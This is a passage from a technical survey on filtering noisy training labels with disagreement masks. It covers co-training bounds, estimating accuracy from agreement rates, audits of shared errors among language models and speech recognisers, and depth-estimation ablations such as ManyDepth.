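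Suppose three checkers like the independent one above also err independently of each other. A majority filter loses 2.8% of the correct labels, compared with 10% for a single checker, and keeps 0.04% of the wrong ones, compared with 1.1%. The consensus filter loses only 0.1% of the correct labels but keeps 3.3% of the wrong ones, because it keeps a label if any one checker agrees with it.

This improvement depends on the checkers making different mistakes. Brodley and Friedl show that if the checkers all confirm the same wrong labels, a majority vote catches no more of them than a single checker would. In their experiments, filtering improved accuracy significantly when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. They recommend consensus filters when data is scarce, because losing an example then does more harm, and majority filters when data is plentiful.

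### What the co-training theorems prove

The main theorems about agreement come from work on co-training, which Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998. In co-training, each example has two parts, called views, and either is enough to determine the answer. For example, a web page has the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. One classifier uses only the words on the page, and the other uses only the words in the links. Both start from a few labelled pages, and then each labels more pages to train the other.

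Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that agreement on unlabelled data can bound how often such classifiers are wrong. Their central assumption is that the two views are independent given the label. Once we know that a page is, say, a professor's home page, knowing the words on the page must not help predict the words in the links.

Under this assumption, the label is the only thing the two views have in common. So if classifiers that use different views agree much more often than chance, the predictions of both must correlate with the label.

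The theorem bounds the first classifier's error on each class separately. Suppose that when the second classifier answers "professor", the first gives a different answer a fraction d of the time. If there is plenty of unlabelled data and the classifiers agree more often than they disagree on every class, the first classifier's error rate on "professor" is at most about d / (1 − 2d). Disagreement of 5% therefore limits the error to about 5.6%. With less data, the bound includes an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the complexity of the classifiers. The theorem also allows the classifiers to decline to answer, but the bound then applies only where they do answer.

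Two classifiers agree perfectly if both label every professor a student and every student a professor. The theorem therefore holds only up to a consistent relabelling of the classes. Unlabelled data can't determine which relabelling is correct, so a small set of labelled examples is needed.

For the mask, independence given the label keeps a low, because the checker is no more likely to mistake a sparrow for a finch when the target has done so. Most pairs of predictors don't satisfy this assumption. If a photograph of a sparrow is blurred, the blur can mislead both of them, and knowing that the bird is a sparrow doesn't remove this shared cause. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the assumption is "at best only approximately true in practice", and suggest extending the bound to views that share a little information beyond the label.

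Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. The positive examples, such as the professors' pages, fall into three groups: those where both classifiers are confident, those where neither is, and those where exactly one is. The condition, called expansion, requires the third group to be at least a fixed fraction ε of the size of the smaller of the other two. One classifier can then always label some examples that the other is unsure about.

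Views can depend heavily on each other and still satisfy this condition. In one of their examples, the second view is an exact copy of the first except that one randomly chosen coordinate takes a new value. In another, the data in each view falls into clusters, and each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other. If the links between clusters spread widely enough, a single label can pass from cluster to cluster until it reaches the whole class.

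Balcan and colleagues make the strong assumption that the classifiers are never confident and wrong. Under this assumption, they prove that repeated rounds of co-training reach any target error ε, in a number of rounds that grows as ε shrinks.

They also informally analyzed what happens when the views conflict on a small share of examples. At first the confident region roughly doubles at regular intervals while its purity falls slowly. But the few negative examples in it multiply in the same way, and they keep arriving after most of the positives are inside, so accuracy rises and then falls. Simulations on artificial data largely matched this prediction. If the process runs long enough, every example ends up labelled positive under their equations.

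These results support disagreement masks less than they might seem to. The theorem of Dasgupta and colleagues applies to a mask if the assumption holds, since it concerns how much error is possible when predictions agree. Balcan and colleagues' result is about learning by co-training, which uses examples where one classifier is confident and the other isn't. A disagreement mask keeps only the examples where the predictions match, so it can clean the targets without teaching the model much that is new.

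### Estimating accuracy from agreement rates

A mask with one checker yields one observable number, the retention rate, which depends on three unknowns: e, a and b. With a third predictor, we can estimate the error rates without knowing any correct answers, if we again assume independence.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from an identity for yes-or-no questions. Two predictors agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

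A₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both err on the same item. If the errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the identity becomes 2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Three predictors give three such equations in three unknowns, with the solution

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the target agrees with each of two checkers on 74% of items, and the checkers agree with each other on 82%. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.36, so the target's error rate e₁ is 20%. The same method gives 10% for each checker.

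If the two checkers instead make identical mistakes, still independent of the target's, each agrees with the target on 74% of items as before, but they agree with each other on all of them. The formula then gives the checkers an error rate of zero and the target 26%, and the agreement rates don't show that this is wrong.

Agreement rates also stay the same if every error rate e changes to 1 − e, which is the same relabelling gap as in the co-training theorem. A later paper with the same title, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), resolves this ambiguity by assuming that most predictors beat chance. It also adds logical constraints, for example that nothing is both a city and an animal, so two predictions that contradict each other reveal an error.

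In the 2014 paper, Platanios and colleagues tested the independence assumption on NELL, a system that learns which noun phrases belong to categories such as "river" or "bird". They used fifteen categories with roughly 20,000 labelled examples each. One classifier used the adjectives that accompany a phrase, one the verbs, and one the surrounding words. The formula that assumes independence was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates were impossible. When they added a fourth classifier and looked for the error rates that fitted the observed agreements with the least dependence, the estimates were off by only 0.5 points on average.

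NELL's developers had worked to make the classifiers' errors independent, but pairs of classifiers still erred together about nine times as often, on average, as independence implies. If each classifier has an error rate of 3%, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 27% of the time, instead of 3%.

The relaxed method did much worse when the evidence was weaker. On a task that used brain scans to identify which of two passages a person was reading, it missed by 11 points with four classifiers and by 4.4 points with eight.

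Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, argues that the three-predictor formula is wrong even for independent classifiers, because it treats independence within each class as independence over the whole collection. Suppose half of the photographs show birds, and each of three classifiers misses 20% of the birds but makes no other errors, so each has an error rate of 10%. If their errors are independent among the birds, any two of them err together on 2% of all photographs, not the 1% that the formula assumes. Each pair then agrees on 84% of the photographs, and the formula estimates each error rate at 8.8% instead of 10%.

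The objection is mathematically correct, but the formula still holds if at least two of the three classifiers have the same error rate on both classes. Corrada-Emmanuel also objects that the formula usually gives an irrational number, whereas the error rate on a finite test must be a ratio of whole numbers. That matters less to anyone who only wants an estimate.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) avoids the first objection by estimating accuracy on each class separately. The method needs at least three classifiers, most of them better than chance, with errors that are independent given the label. Its estimates then approach the true values, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of items.

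Corrada-Emmanuel's own method counts how often each of the eight possible voting patterns of three classifiers occurs and, assuming that their errors are independent, solves exactly for their error rates. The equations always have two candidate solutions, and choosing between them requires outside knowledge. When the errors are correlated, the solution sometimes contains a complex number or a proportion outside the range from 0 to 1, which shows that the independence assumption has failed. Majority voting can't reveal this failure because it always returns a plausible answer.

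Some correlated classifiers also produce sensible-looking answers, so getting one doesn't show that the assumption holds. Corrada-Emmanuel trained the classifiers on separate sets of features to make them as independent as possible, but never found a test on which their errors were exactly uncorrelated. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes adding a fourth classifier, solving the equations for each group of three, and treating conflicting answers as a sign of correlated errors.

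Even a practitioner who knew the exact error rate e wouldn't know which targets are wrong. They could use e to decide whether a mask is worth applying, since a mask removes more good labels than bad ones when e is small.

### Why independence decays during training

So far a and b have been fixed numbers. If one of the two predictors is the model being trained, a and b change as it learns.

At the start of training, the bird classifier guesses at random among ten species. It matches 10% of labels, whether they are correct or wrong, so a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The mask discards 900 of the 1,000 photographs, and because a equals 1 − b, the error rate among the rest is still 20%.

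At the other extreme, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that a large network trained for long enough without a mask can fit every label, including random ones. Then a = 1 and b = 0, the mask keeps everything, and the error rate is again 20%. The mask helps only between these extremes, when the model has learned the general pattern but hasn't memorised the exceptions.

A mask that begins in this period delays memorisation because the model no longer trains on the targets the mask removes. The model still trains on the wrong targets that the mask keeps, and it grows more certain of them. Starting the mask later gives the model more time to learn, but until then it trains on every wrong target.

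A model can also memorise wrong labels quickly. If the source of the targets labels every young gull as a skua, the model learns this as readily as a true rule. Unless it has learned about gulls from other data, its predictions would not expose the mistake at any point in training.

Wang and Zhou (2007), in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, proved a version of this for two classifiers that label data for each other and treat those labels as true. If one classifier trains on far more labels from its partner than true labels, the differences between the two classifiers and between their error rates become arbitrarily small with high probability.

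Wang and Zhou's experiments show that growing agreement can be misleading. Two different learning algorithms started with 20 labelled tic-tac-toe boards and then labelled more boards for each other over 50 rounds. Their error rates barely changed, from about 43% to 42%, but their disagreement fell from 19.7% to 8.4%. By the identity for yes-or-no questions, the chance that one repeated the other's mistake rose from about 0.77 to 0.90. These chances are approximate because Wang and Zhou measured errors and disagreement on different boards.

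The decay did not happen in every experiment. In the same paper, one classifier learned to recognise web pages for courses from their text alone, and another from their links alone. By similar arithmetic, their shared-error rate fell from about 0.57 to 0.42 in the run with the fewest labels and stayed near 0.4 in the other two. Separate inputs give each classifier evidence that the other's labels can't remove. This favours checkers that use different information from the model, such as optical flow to check depth, over copies of the model.

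Wang and Zhou also proved that two classifiers can improve each other without separate views if they start out different enough. Using different learning algorithms or settings can be enough. But the classifiers become more alike as they improve. In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, Wang and Zhou (2017) show that error rates and disagreement both settle after a number of rounds. They add that when no disagreement remains, the process is self-training, in which a model learns from its own output.

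A checker that never learns from a model can still share the model's errors if both learned from the same data. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses disagreement to find a finished model's mistakes on new data. This requires a checker that agrees with the model where it is right and disagrees where it is wrong. Agreement is usually easy to get because the checker trained on the same examples, but the checker often fails to disagree where it should, which makes the model seem more accurate than it is.

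Chen and colleagues' remedy relies on the fact that a checker can expose a model's error without knowing the right answer, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake. They train a group of checkers, which can be wrong if they are wrong in different ways, and mark an item as doubtful if few of them match the model. They then give the doubtful items labels that differ from the model's, train a new group partly on those items, and repeat, so that each group finds errors the last one missed. On photographs from wildlife cameras, one version of this method reduced the error in estimating the model's accuracy by at least 70% compared with existing methods.

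### Why the kept data lean towards easy items

The false-drop rate b is an average, and the rate varies widely between items. If the checker's errors are independent of the target's, b on any group of items equals the checker's error rate on that group, so it is highest on the items that are hardest for the checker.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 photographs are easy and 200 are hard, perhaps because the bird is far away. The targets are wrong on 15% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, and the checker is wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The overall error rates are still 20% and 10%, and within each group the errors are independent and evenly spread.

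| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 800 | 200 |
| Correct labels | 680 | 120 |
| Correct labels kept | 646 | 84 |
| Wrong labels kept | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Error among kept labels | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Hard photographs make up 20% of the collection and 15% of the correct labels, but only 11.5% of the correct labels that the mask keeps. More than half of the correct labels it removes are hard ones. The hard labels it keeps are also wrong much more often than the easy ones, because both predictors tend to be wrong in the same places. The overall error rate among kept labels is 0.45%, which is 1.5 times the rate when errors were independent across the whole collection.

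This matters because a correct label on a photograph that the model gets wrong teaches it more than one on a photograph it already recognises. When the checker is the model itself, as in the caption projects, the mask can also keep dropping the same hard examples, because the model trains on fewer of them and so improves less on them.

The same thing happens to rare cases, even if they aren't blurred or distant. Brodley and Friedl warn that a correct exception to a general rule can look like a labelling mistake. For example, the label "bird" on a penguin conflicts with a checker's learned rule that birds have visible wings and perch in trees. Their consensus filter keeps such an example if at least one checker can learn the exception, which is another reason to choose checkers that work differently from one another.

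Loosening the threshold only for hard items admits many wrong labels. In the example, accepting every label on the hard items would recover the 36 correct ones that the mask dropped but also admit 77 more wrong ones.

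## Audits of agreement against known answers

Researchers can measure the shared-error rate a and the false-drop rate b on questions whose right answers they already know. They collect two predictions for each question and count how often a wrong prediction matches the other one and how often a right prediction doesn't. These audits don't train a model, so both rates stay fixed. Most audits publish other figures, from which a and b can usually be calculated. The results vary widely. The rate a is about 1% when two speech recognisers both have to reproduce a sentence that a child was reading aloud, and about 70% when a language model checks its own answers.

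### Two language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly. They compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards, using the models' recorded answers. Stanford's Helm had 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options each, and the leaderboard of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%.

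These figures give only part of a. A second model confirms a wrong target if it is also wrong and picks the same wrong option, and the 60% measures only how often two wrong models pick the same option. The rest can be estimated from the paper's appendix. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 69% of all questions and on 24% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. So at least one is wrong on 41% of the questions, both are wrong on 16%, and both choose the same wrong option on 10%. If the two models are equally accurate, each is wrong on 29% of the questions, a is about 0.34 and b is about 0.17.

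If errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the share of wrong answers that the mask keeps (a) would be about 0.10. A mask built from this pair would keep 69% of all answers and lower the error rate from 29% to 14%. On the harder Hugging Face questions, a and the share of correct answers that the mask drops (b) are both about 0.30, and the mask would lower the error rate from 54% to 33%.

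Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differ. Their fitted equations predict that two Helm models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, choose the same wrong option on 74% of the questions they both get wrong. The same arithmetic gives an a of about 0.45 and a b of about 0.07, so this pair would let through a larger share of wrong answers but lose far fewer correct ones. Its mask would still cut the error rate roughly in half, from 15% to 8%.

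The retention rate can be a misleading measure of the quality of targets. Kim and colleagues had one model grade others by checking whether their answers matched its own, so each grade was a retention rate. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger ones, because it rejected right answers to questions it had gotten wrong.

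Some answers counted as shared mistakes are actually correct. In an earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions on a test of more than 12,000. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option marked wrong, and for six of them the answer key was faulty or more than one option was correct. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional. But accurate models are especially likely to agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong, so faulty keys probably explain a little of why shared errors rise with accuracy.

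Newer models still share errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, questions that only one or two models failed inflate it, and it isn't comparable with the 60% on Helm.

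The 15 models were right on 75% of the questions on average. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote of all 15 was right on 84%, while the best single model was right on 91%. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models never received or to a court ruling too recent for their training data. Models that lack the same information are likely to make the same plausible guess, whichever company built them.

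### A model that agrees with itself

A check that takes fewer resources is to ask one model the same question many times. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The most common answer is the target, and it passes the check if at least 80% of the 50 answers match it.

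This check kept 77% of the GPQA answers from GPT-4.1, the largest model, and lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%, so a is about 0.71 and b about 0.17. It worked better on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt told the model to reason step by step. There it kept 59% of the answers and lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%, so a is about 0.39 and b about 0.27.

Repeated answers come from the same network, so anything that biases one answer tends to bias all of them. Ding tested one such bias by changing the order of the options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them, and both models tested chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. Some of the apparent agreement therefore came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

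Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three models from another company, Anthropic, but on only 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of their 14 shared errors, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Given each model's preference for certain letters, chance would produce matches on 27% to 38% of shared errors, and the result for Opus could be chance. If GPT-4.1 missed about half of these questions, as it did in the larger audit, a is between 0.25 and 0.4.

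These numbers are too small to rank the Claude models as checkers, but they are close to what the much larger Helm data imply. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and on one of these they all chose the same option, so the answer key may be wrong there too.

### Claims that are true or false

With only two possible answers, any two wrong predictions are identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this case with 15 open-weight models on five datasets of claims. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim, which they call false agreement. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

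false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

When two models each accept false claims at rate p, dividing the rate at which both accept them by p gives the shared-error rate on false claims, a = p + ρ(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, a is 0.49 when the correlation is 0.36 and 0.41 when it is 0.26.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They read each model's judgement with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Choosing a checker from another family reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different type of probe it raised false agreement slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so someone choosing a checker learns much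 more from testing the pair than from knowing who made each model.

Disagreement exposed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate reader's errors, depending on the probe, so a is about 0.6 when that reader supplies the target. Reading internal activity gave less false agreement than reading the models' answers (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers. The measurement cannot be used to estimate b because it leaves out true claims.

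Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "A is smaller than B" and "A is larger than B". If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. Unlike the three-predictor formula, this method doesn't assume independent errors. But it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these cases are common among accurate, consistent models. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of their shared errors.

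A confidence score can find some of the false claims that both probes accept. The claims that both accepted were ranked by how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with the other. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing. In the most doubtful tenth of the agreed claims, 23% were false, compared with 10% overall. Adding a confidence check to a disagreement mask would remove some shared errors, along with about three correct items for each wrong one.

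### Children reading aloud

Agreement did much better in a study of children's speech. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the Whisper recogniser on 1,551 recordings of Dutch children aged 7 to 11 reading aloud (*Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*). The standard version made at least one error on 56.2% of the recordings, and the version fine-tuned (trained further) on similar recordings did so on 24.3%.

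They then kept a transcript only if it exactly matched the prompt, the text the child was supposed to read. With the fine-tuned recogniser, this kept 42.1% of the recordings, with errors in 2.8% of them. Requiring both recognisers to match the prompt kept 26.6%, with errors in 1.7%. The second recogniser therefore contributed little to the fall from 56.2% to 1.7%, most of which came from better training and the prompt.

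The prompt plays the same part as the captions in Witbrock and Hauptmann's project. It is a free target that is wrong whenever the child says something else, which happened on 54.4% of the Dutch recordings. Lathouwers and colleagues ran the same test on English recordings, where the children misread only 6.7%. Taking the prompt as the target and the recognisers as the check gives these approximate rates:

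| Recordings and check | Kept | Error among kept | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, standard Whisper | 34.0% | 19.3% | 12% | 39% |
| Dutch, fine-tuned Whisper | 42.1% | 2.8% | 2% | 9% |
| Dutch, both | 26.6% | 1.7% | 1% | 42% |
| English, standard Whisper | 70.6% | 2.2% | 23% | 26% |
| English, fine-tuned Whisper | 65.9% | 1.8% | 18% | 31% |
| English, both | 55.9% | 1.6% | 13% | 41% |

The Dutch recordings have a low a because a wrong prompt passes only if the child misreads it and the recogniser still outputs exactly the intended words. The recogniser never receives the prompt, so it can do this only by correcting the child's mistake. The standard Whisper did so on about 12% of the misread recordings, probably because its training favours tidy text over literal transcription. Fine-tuning on literal transcripts of children presumably taught the other version to keep the mistakes. A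 sentence also allows many more possible errors than a four-option question, so two sources seldom make the same error by chance.

The error rate among kept items can't be used in place of *a*. The final error rates are almost the same in the two languages, 1.6% and 1.7%, but the English check let through about 13% of the wrong prompts and the Dutch check about 1%. The English error rate is low mainly because few prompts were wrong to begin with. The English labels mark mispronounced prompts, and a recogniser may often turn a slightly mispronounced word into the right one.

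In the Dutch check, the fine-tuned recogniser alone kept about 653 recordings, 18 of them with errors. Adding the standard recogniser reduced this to about 413, 7 of them with errors. The addition therefore removed about 11 bad transcripts and 229 good ones, or roughly 20 good ones for each bad one.

There is some evidence that different versions of Whisper share mistakes. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked phrases that seven recognisers had invented in 3,611 difficult clips from company earnings calls. Thirteen phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", appeared in all seven recognisers' lists, and the lists of three Whisper versions were among the most alike. These results don't give a value for a, because Barański and colleagues compared lists of phrases instead of matching inventions clip by clip, and they chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.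 The results do suggest that comparing two related recognisers is a poor check on very short recordings, where one stock phrase can be the entire transcript.

Dutch dialogue gave a better test of the two recognisers because there was no prompt, so a language model, GPT-5, judged whether each transcript looked odd. Applying this check to the fine-tuned recogniser's transcripts kept 79.4% of the recordings, with errors in 11.1%. Also requiring the standard recogniser to produce identical text kept 40.5%, with errors in 2.6%. With the fine-tuned transcript as the target, a fell from about 0.36 to 0.04 and b rose from about 0.06 to nearly 0.5. Here, adding the standard recogniser removed four good transcripts for every bad one. It still had some use despite being related to the fine-tuned recogniser, partly because it did so badly on this speech that it had few chances to make exactly the same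 mistakes.

Low error rates like these can hide a serious problem if the goal is to train a recogniser on the transcripts that pass the prompt check. A correct transcript fails this check only when the child misread the prompt, so the roughly 540 correct transcripts that the fine-tuned recogniser's check discarded were all of misread sentences. The few misread sentences that it kept all had wrong transcripts, because the transcripts matched the prompt and the speech didn't.

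The kept data would contain plenty of fluent reading but no correctly transcribed misreadings. A recogniser trained on them might well learn to overlook misreadings, a serious fault in software that teaches children to read. Lathouwers and colleagues did not train any model on the kept transcripts, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Tokens from a teacher that has the answer

Language models learn from text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and a teacher can be reliable on some tokens but not others. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines on-policy self-distillation, in which the student and teacher are the same model with different prompts. The student writes a solution to a maths problem. The teacher, whose prompt also contains the correct answer, then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the solution,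 and the student trains to match them.

To find out where these targets are bad, Liu and colleagues took solutions that the student, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, had answered correctly. In each solution they selected up to five points where the teacher was uncertain between several tokens. They inserted each of the teacher's three most probable tokens and had the student finish the solution six times without the answer in its prompt. They called the teacher unreliable at a point if fewer than 40% of the continuations from each token were right, and reliable if at least two of the tokens led to the right answer at least 75% of the time. They excluded points that met neither criterion.

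Only 8 points were unreliable and 271 were reliable. Four measures of the teacher's uncertainty at each point barely separated the two groups, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57. How early the point came in the solution separated them much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.95). Presumably an early token can commit the student to an approach it can't complete, while later the teacher is often choosing between two ways of writing the same step.

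This audit sets no threshold, so it gives neither a nor b. AUROC summarises the trade-off between them over all possible thresholds. With AUROCs so close to 0.5, a mask based on the teacher's uncertainty would probably have dropped good and bad tokens at almost the same rate.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the gap between teacher and student is also a poor guide, because a large gap can mean either that the teacher is wrong or that several continuations are equally good. That is plausible, but all four measures they tested concern the teacher alone, so the audit doesn't directly test a disagreement mask. They also selected only points where the teacher was already uncertain, which leaves an uncertainty score little room to separate reliable points from unreliable ones. With eight unreliable points, the 0.83 figure is rough, and the interval for one uncertainty measure reaches 0.84.

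Only this audit led to a training experiment. Liu and colleagues gave early tokens less weight in the loss, and the average score on four maths benchmarks rose from 70.3 to 70.7. Two other models gained 0.4 and 0.5 points. An existing method guided by the teacher's uncertainty scored 1.1 points below the version with equal weights, and another guided by the ratio of teacher to student probabilities scored 2.1 points below it, but both also change the loss in other ways.

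Liu and colleagues repeated the testing three times but not the training, so gains this small could be luck. On one competition benchmark, the position weights alone lowered the score slightly, and it rose only when the researchers also averaged the loss within each solution before averaging over solutions. So a score that separates unreliable tokens from reliable ones fairly well in an audit made little difference to the trained model. Only 3% of the labelled points were unreliable, so there were few bad targets to remove.

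## Experiments that mask pixels

An audit counts the errors that a mask would remove, but testing whether removing them helps requires a training experiment. This is usually an ablation, in which researchers train one network with the mask and one without it, then compare both networks' predictions with true measurements. Images suit such experiments because a single frame can supply more than 100,000 targets, and the bad ones tend to occur in patches, such as the pixels covering a moving car.

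### Checking two frames against one

*The Temporal Opportunist* (Watson et al., 2021) introduced ManyDepth, a network that estimates depth from the current video frame and the one before it. For each pixel, the network uses the estimated camera motion to compute where the point would have appeared in the previous frame at each of a series of candidate depths, and records how badly the image features in the two places match. These mismatches make up the cost volume, and the candidate with the smallest mismatch gives one depth estimate, D_cv. The rest of the network combines the cost volume with the current frame to produce the final depth.

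The matching and the training loss both assume a static scene. For the moving car in the earlier example, which is 10 m away, the best match and the lowest loss are both at 16.7 m. Because its input and target indicate the same wrong depth, the network learns to copy the cost volume on moving objects too. Watson and colleagues found that moving cars became holes in the depth map, far worse than the similar holes that single-frame networks produce.

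Their checker is a second network that estimates depth, D̂, from the current frame alone and so has no cost volume to copy. It trains on the same kind of loss and can also go wrong on moving objects, but its mistakes are usually much milder. ManyDepth flags a pixel when

max( (D_cv − D̂) / D̂ , (D̂ − D_cv) / D_cv ) > 1

which means that one depth is more than twice the other. On flagged pixels it ignores the usual loss, which compares colours between frames, and trains the main network to reproduce D̂ instead. No gradient flows back into the single-frame network, which is needed only during training.

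The factor of two is loose enough that the rule would miss the example car, whose two depths differ by a factor of 1.67. The rule would catch the car only if it moved more than 0.25 m, over half as far as the camera. The rule does catch vehicles that keep pace with the camera, because they hardly shift in the image and therefore seem extremely far away.

Watson and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the KITTI driving scenes. They measured error as the average difference between predicted and true depth, as a share of the true depth.

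| Version | Relative depth error |
|---|---|
| Single-frame network of the same design as the checker | 0.115 |
| ManyDepth with no mask and no replacement target | 0.113 |
| Flagged pixels masked, no replacement target | 0.154 |
| Complete method | 0.098 |
| Complete method, mask from Competitive Collaboration | 0.099 |
| Complete method, mask from Monodepth2 | 0.099 |

Dropping the loss without replacing it was worse than leaving the bad loss in. It raised the error by 36% and made the network much less accurate than one that never uses the previous frame.

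One likely reason is that the mask removes the examples the network most needs. It keeps only pixels where the cost volume roughly matches the single-frame depth, so the cost volume is fairly reliable wherever the loss applies. The network learns to copy the cost volume, and no loss corrects the resulting errors on moving cars.

The mask also drops good targets, because it only checks the matching, not the loss. On a blank wall, many candidate depths match about equally well, so the smallest mismatch can be at almost any depth. D_cv may then be wrong by more than a factor of two even though nothing in the scene moves and the colour loss is sound.

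The choice of mask mattered little when Watson and colleagues combined it with the replacement target. Two masks that don't compare depths worked about as well as the ratio rule. Competitive Collaboration's mask uses a learned probability that each pixel is static. Monodepth2, a widely used single-frame depth method, ignores a pixel when the neighbouring frame matches it better without correction for camera motion than with it.

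The replacement target probably explains this, because it limits the harm from masking a static pixel by mistake. The pixel still gets a target, which on average is only slightly less accurate than the complete method's output. The test also averages over all measured pixels, and moving vehicles cover a small part of most KITTI scenes, so a mask that found those vehicles much better would barely change the average.

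How much a mask helps in an experiment also depends on the rest of the method. During training, ManyDepth sometimes replaces the cost volume with zeros, to prepare the network for the start of a video, and sometimes builds it from two copies of the same frame, to prepare the network for a stationary camera. Both changes force the network to learn depth from the current frame.

| | Without these changes | With them |
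|---|---|---|
| No mask or replacement target | 0.284 | 0.113 |
| Mask and replacement target | 0.100 | 0.098 |

Adding the mask and its replacement target gives an improvement of 0.184 in the left column but only 0.015 in the right column. Either remedy alone removes most of the damage caused by relying too heavily on the cost volume, so whichever is added second seems to add almost nothing.

### What flow adds to ManyDepth

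*UM-Depth* (Um, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ratio rule and the replacement target, and lowers the KITTI error from 0.098 to 0.089. It also labels each pixel as moving or static by comparing estimated optical flow with the flow implied by depth and camera motion. This second mask doesn't drop any pixels. Near the borders between moving and static regions, an extra loss makes the network's internal features similar for neighbouring pixels with the same label and different for neighbours with different labels, which should sharpen the depth edge around a car.

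The threshold is the average difference between the two flows in the image. Some pixels will always be above the average, so the method labels part of the image as moving even when the scene is static. A mask that dropped the loss there would throw away good targets in every image. The same mistakes presumably do less harm in an extra loss with a weight of 0.1.

Without the flow part, the relative error was 0.094, about 0.005 higher than with it. A measure that squares the depth errors, and so emphasizes large ones, was slightly better without the flow part (0.645 against 0.667). Replacing the network's new encoder, which extracts image features, with a conventional one raised the relative error to 0.095, so the encoder mattered about as much as the flow part.

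On Cityscapes, a set of videos from busy city streets, the method had a slightly higher relative error than ManyDepth (0.116 against 0.114) but a lower root-mean-square error (5.87 m against 6.22 m). If the flow comparison mainly helped with moving objects, it should have produced a clear gain on Cityscapes.

The network also estimates its uncertainty at each pixel and recalculates the depth of the most uncertain fifth of pixels. Removing both steps raised the KITTI error only from 0.089 to 0.091.

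### When a depth prior damages good geometry

All the masks so far protect a network from a bad colour loss. Xiao, Goan and colleagues (2026), in *In Depth We Trust*, had a colour loss that was reliable in most places but extra depth targets that weren't.

They work with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large collection of soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until rendered images match a set of photographs. Blank walls and sparse photographs leave the geometry uncertain. A common remedy is a depth prior, a depth map that an existing model predicts from each photograph. They fit the scale and offset of each map to a sparse set of known 3D points, then add a loss that pulls the scene's depth towards the fitted map.

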